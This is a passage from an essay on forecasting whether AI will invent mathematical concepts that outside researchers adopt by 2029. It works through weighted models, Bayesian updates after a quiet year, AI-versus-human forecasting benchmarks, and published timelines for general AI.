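Tao describes five stages in the life of a solved problem: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting the community to digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory. The last stage is the slowest. Twenty outside papers would show that a concept had reached roughly the fourth stage. A "no" in 2029 would therefore be weak evidence that AI had invented nothing of value, so a forecaster who cares about invention itself should also ask the question with a deadline of 2035.

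### Three models of the next three years

The reference classes already counted lead to very different forecasts. About 72% of dated predicted limits would be overcome within three years at the generous judge's rate, and 33% at the strict judge's rate. About 5% of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list would be resolved in that time. None of these classes consists of new concepts, so the forecaster has to decide what each has in common with the event being forecast.

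The recent-limits model treats concept-making like the other things people recently said AI would not do. It gives 75%, close to the generous figure.

In a slow-recognition model, AI soon produces good concepts, but mathematicians need time to take them up. Suppose suitable concepts appear at a rate of 0.6 a year, and each takes two years to be used in twenty papers. A concept must then appear by the end of 2027 to be early enough, and the chance of that is 1 − e^(−0.6), or 45%. Without the delay, the same rate would give 83% over three years.

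The third model allows for a real barrier. One candidate is the lack of a training reward for good concepts. Avigad suggests that grading each move only by whether the whole attempt succeeds may produce cleverness but not creativity. History gives some support to the idea that extra effort does not quickly make new concepts easier to find. Ord notes that someone could have explained the key ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon of drawing in the sand, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them.

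Even under the barrier model, the forecast is 10% rather than zero, because AI might find a useful concept by luck or the judge might be lenient. There is also testimony against any barrier from Sahai (2026), who says in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* that the AI systems he has worked with are "already producing beautiful new ideas". He gives no examples, and an idea need not be a concept in the sense of the question, so his remark is a reason to keep the weight on the barrier modest but not to drop it.

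With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined forecast is the weighted average:

0.5 × 75% + 0.3 × 45% + 0.2 × 10% = 53%

### Revising the forecast after a quiet year

Suppose that 2027 ends without the event. The models that expected it most strongly should lose weight. If each model's hazard rate is constant, the chance of a quiet first year is the cube root of the chance of three quiet years. For the recent-limits model, that is the cube root of 0.25, or 63%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the corresponding chance and rescales the results to add up to 1:

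| Model | Starting weight | Three-year forecast | Chance of a quiet first year | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent limits | 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 0.42 |
| Slow recognition | 0.3 | 45% | 82% | 0.33 |
| Real barrier | 0.2 | 10% | 97% | 0.26 |

The new weights add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The forecast for the remaining two years falls to about 38%, mainly because less time is left. Even with the old weights, it would have fallen to 41%. After a second quiet year, the three models would have almost equal weight and the forecast for 2029 would be about 20%.

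But a constant rate is unrealistic here, because mathematicians could hardly write twenty papers about a new concept within months. If only a tenth of each model's three-year probability fell in 2027, a quiet year would barely change the weights (0.49, 0.30 and 0.21), and the forecast would still be about 50%. A forecaster who ignores this delay will adjust the forecast too much after a quiet first year.

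Partial progress can be more informative. Suppose the chance of five outside papers by the end of 2027 is 60% under the recent-limits model, 20% under slow recognition and 5% under a barrier. Seeing five such papers would raise the probability of the recent-limits model from 50% to about 81%. The forecaster should write down the chances of a signal like this at the start, before knowing the result and being tempted to explain it away.

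### How much the weights matter

No data fix the weights, so the forecaster should vary them:

| Recent limits | Slow recognition | Real barrier | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 53% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 34% |

The figures inside the models matter just as much. If the recent-limits model used the strict judge's 33% instead of 75%, the forecast would be 32% with the original weights. Lowering the barrier model from 10% to zero would take only two points off the forecast. It is therefore more useful to decide how closely inventing concepts resembles what AI did in 2025 and 2026 than to argue about whether a barrier makes the event unlikely or impossible.

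### Checking against trends

AI is still improving quickly at proving theorems. First Proof (2026) tested five systems in early October on ten new problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. The best system, a harness called ProofCouncil, answered nine correctly, two more than in the previous batch, and its cost fell from $3,200 to $1,888. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven for $36. Together, the five systems answered all ten correctly.

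Those scores measure proof, so they cannot be used to forecast progress on concepts. Other findings from the referees are more relevant to the 20 papers. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Outsiders will be slow to adopt a concept from a paper that explains it badly and does not connect it with what they know, so these findings favour the slow-recognition model.

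The number theorist Calegari (2026) gives another reason for caution in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, using the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Daniel Gorenstein announced a programme for the classification in 1972 and declared it complete in 1983, although one case took about two more decades. This success reduced interest in the subject, even though rich questions remained. A concept that AI invents to settle a famous problem could be neglected in the same way, because many people who might have used it would move on.

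The opposite could also happen. The same post quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, a mathematician who found that OpenAI claimed in its October release to have settled every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Researchers in a field like that need new work, and exploring the ideas in the AI proofs is an obvious choice.

Another check is to break the event into steps and multiply their probabilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI proposes a suitable concept by the end of 2027, a 75% chance that outsiders then find it useful, a 70% chance that they write twenty papers in time, and a 90% chance that the logs can be used to establish who proposed it. The product is 38%, well below 53%.

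Long chains of probabilities often give estimates that are too low because they follow a single attempt. If AI proposes five promising concepts, each with a 10% chance of catching on, the chance that at least one does is 41%. With ten concepts, it is 65%. But mathematicians have limited attention, so ten concepts would compete for readers and the true figure would be lower. The disagreement between 38% and 53% is a reason to recheck both estimates, and perhaps to settle somewhere between them.

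### Combining several forecasters

Other people will give different answers, and the median is a simple way to combine them. If five forecasters say 20%, 45%, 60%, 65% and 70%, the median is 60%. If the lowest answer were 1% instead, the median would still be 60%, but the mean would drop from 52% to 48%.

The average of several forecasts can be too close to 50% when the forecasters know different things. Suppose two people both start at 50%, and each then sees separate evidence that raises their estimate to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds to get 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or 69%. Extremising corrects the average by raising its odds to a power greater than 1, which moves the probability further from 50%. If both people had seen the same evidence, the right power would be 1, and the forecast would stay at 60%.

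Extremising forecasts about AI in mathematics would be risky, because forecasters mostly share the same public evidence and have often erred in the same direction. The experts in the 2022 tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025. Squaring their odds would have lowered the forecast to 0.9% and nearly doubled its logarithmic penalty, from 2.45 to 4.7. Extremising also makes almost no difference to a forecast of 53%, because it is so close to 50%.

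The choice of forecasters also matters. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. This supports giving AI experts more weight than superforecasters get on most subjects, but the record covers one period of fast progress and could mislead in a slower one.

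The 20 papers also depend on what mathematicians choose to do. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known forecast of AI up to 2026 and finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, while its political and cultural ones mostly did not. A forecaster with a good record on benchmarks may therefore not be good at predicting which ideas mathematicians will adopt. It would make sense to ask journal editors or historians of mathematics about adoption.

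### Conditional questions

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely an event is if something else happens first. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because decision-makers cannot tell from a bare probability whether their own actions would change it. For example, a university might want to know the chance of the 20 papers both if AI companies publish complete logs of how their systems found each result and if they do not.

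Conditional forecasts also expose inconsistencies. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a laboratory will report a training reward for good definitions by the end of 2027. If the forecaster gives the event a 70% chance if this happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, the overall forecast must be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 36%, or 53%. An overall forecast of 65% would be inconsistent with these estimates, so the forecaster must have made a mistake.

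The difference between 70% and 36% does not measure the reward's effect. Laboratories may find a good reward only if their models already have a strong sense of which concepts matter, in which case better models would lead to both the reward and the papers. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that forecasters can get closer to the causal effect by including the other factors in the forecast and comparing cases that differ only in the factor of interest. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about but feasible for an AI forecaster.

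Nobody has shown that AI forecasters can make conditional or causal forecasts well. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. They can't replay history this way, so a causal forecast about mathematics would be much harder to check.

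### AI systems as forecasters

For the main question, an AI system could be another member of the group. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its "dataset" questions come from regular series such as share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold. Because no superforecaster has answered the newest questions, the benchmark uses Brier scores adjusted for each question's difficulty.

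The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the remaining gap at 0.017 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace. It projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

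The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to produce the final answer. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are compatible with equal skill but do not establish it, and the institute describes them as evidence of parity, not evidence that AI is better.

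Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that AI has even matched human forecasters. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast*, is that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers, and teams did better than individuals in the Good Judgment Project's randomised trials. The company also objects that many "market" questions, such as whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered using only a sports database.

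Copying is a more serious worry. GPT-4.5, an earlier model, saw the market prices before answering, and its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Another worry is luck. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), one forecaster notes that with enough AI entries, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. If fifty weaker systems each had an independent 2% chance of passing it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

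Some of these objections apply to people as well. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. After correction for the number of tests, none had beaten the market, and a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The comparison favours people in one respect because, as a reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* points out, it sets a single AI against the median of a human crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of its members.

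*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest that used fresh human forecasts, so the complaint about old ones doesn't apply. Ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, which shows the value of choosing forecasters carefully.

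The best AI systems are probably close to very good human forecasters on short-term questions with plenty of data, but the evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, concludes that nobody has tested the claims strictly enough to rule out noise or leakage, in which a system sees information from after the forecast date.

The question about concepts, by contrast, runs for three years, has no close precedent and has no active market to copy. AI forecasters also share the human weakness on this subject. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A sensible forecaster would include an AI system's answer and read its reasons, but would not give it extra weight because of its ForecastBench score.

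### Settling and scoring the forecast

Judges who know the forecasts may be biased on close calls. Outcome-blind resolution reduces this risk. Before the deadline, two mathematicians apply the rules to past and hypothetical cases, and the forecaster rewrites any rule on which they disagree. At the end, a judge who has not seen the forecasts reads the candidate papers, mixed with papers about recent human concepts, and decides whether each paper really uses its concept. The judge should not know which concepts came from AI. Someone else can check the logs.

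The forecast should allow for wrong rulings. If the event has a 53% chance of being true, and the judge would miss 15% of true cases and wrongly accept 10% of false ones, the chance of a "yes" ruling is 0.53 × 85% + 0.47 × 10%, or about 50%. The adjustment is small here, but for rare events it can be larger than the original probability.

The result alone will be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, because a forecast of 53% gets a Brier penalty of 0.22 if the answer is yes and 0.28 if it is no. It will distinguish more clearly between the separate models. If the answer is yes, the recent-limits model gets a penalty of 0.06 and the barrier model gets 0.81. If it is no, they get 0.56 and 0.01, respectively.

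The forecaster should publish the models, weights and reasons with the final number, and date every revision. Related questions also help, such as whether outsiders will write five papers by the end of 2028 or a hundred by 2032, although their answers will be correlated.

### Published forecasts of when the gap will close

Most published forecasts concern AI in general. In April and May 2026, the LEAP panel considered a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039,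 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

Those years apply only if the event happens, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the chance by 2039 is about 20%. These figures are consistent with 53% for the 20 papers by 2029, because an AI could invent a useful concept while still being worse than people at law or management. The standard for mathematics is also lower than it looks, since someone can outperform 90% of mathematicians without ever creating a theory.

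The panel answered before the autumn results, and part of its survey was out of date almost immediately. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

Dwarkesh Patel forecasts a much earlier date in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He accepts that AI has progressed more on mathematical tasks that are easy to check than on new theories. But he argues that AI research needs little theory, so AI can soon automate it, and that the automated research will then produce systems that match experts in every other field.

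The evidence for the first half of that argument is fairly good. Patel cites METR's finding that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. For theory building, the second half depends on faster AI research finding whatever is missing. Faster research may find it if good concepts need only better algorithms, but will help less if they need years of feedback from mathematicians. Even if Patel is right, an AI that begins to invent concepts in 2029 would be too late to collect 20 papers that year.

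In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a median of 2040 for full automation. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10% to 20%, because he doubts that AI can improve itself very far with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and data. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%. Paul Christiano is also at the early end, giving a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Ord told Wiblin (2026) in July that general AI could easily be more than a decade away.

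Many mathematicians expect people to keep an important role, but they do not all mean the same thing. Some are talking about what AI will be able to do. In the March interview with Patel, Tao expected combinations of people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) quotes a summary of a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, according to which human expertise will remain essential for identifying promising questions and providing key ideas. That claim would be false if AI did both better than any person.

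Forecasts of this kind can become outdated quickly. In July, Moradifam (2026) wrote in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that general-purpose language models can struggle to keep a long argument consistent as a whole. By the end of November, Claude had helped produce a checked proof of about 17 million lines. Moradifam also expects people to keep deciding which questions matter. That forecast has held up better, though it is partly a claim about who has the right to decide.

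Others make no claim about ability. Sahai expects AI to have ideas that people cannot yet imagine, but still thinks the world will need more mathematicians. If an AI designed an enormous fusion power plant based on principles nobody had thought of, he would want communities of people to understand why it was safe before anyone built it. *Math after AI* warns that anyone who hopes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories will be disappointed. It bases the human role on education, curiosity and keeping science understandable.

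| Source | Forecast or claim | Capability or value |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | General AI by about 2050, if it comes before 2100 | Capability |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030 | Capability |
| Erdil, in Patel's debate | Full automation, median 2040 | Capability |
| Ord | People keep an advantage in questions and new fields for now | Capability |
| Avigad | AI does not yet have deep new insights, and people choose what is interesting | Both |
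| Sahai | People must understand what AI discovers | Value |
| *Math after AI* | Human curiosity is worth keeping | Value |

Tao warns that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI's abilities is true with whether they would like it to be. The 20 papers would count against Ord's view that people still have an advantage in creating new mathematics, though not decisively, since a single concept is less than a whole field. They would not affect Sahai's argument. His position suggests a different forecast of how many mathematicians universities and governments will choose to employ, which a count of research posts in 2035 could settle.
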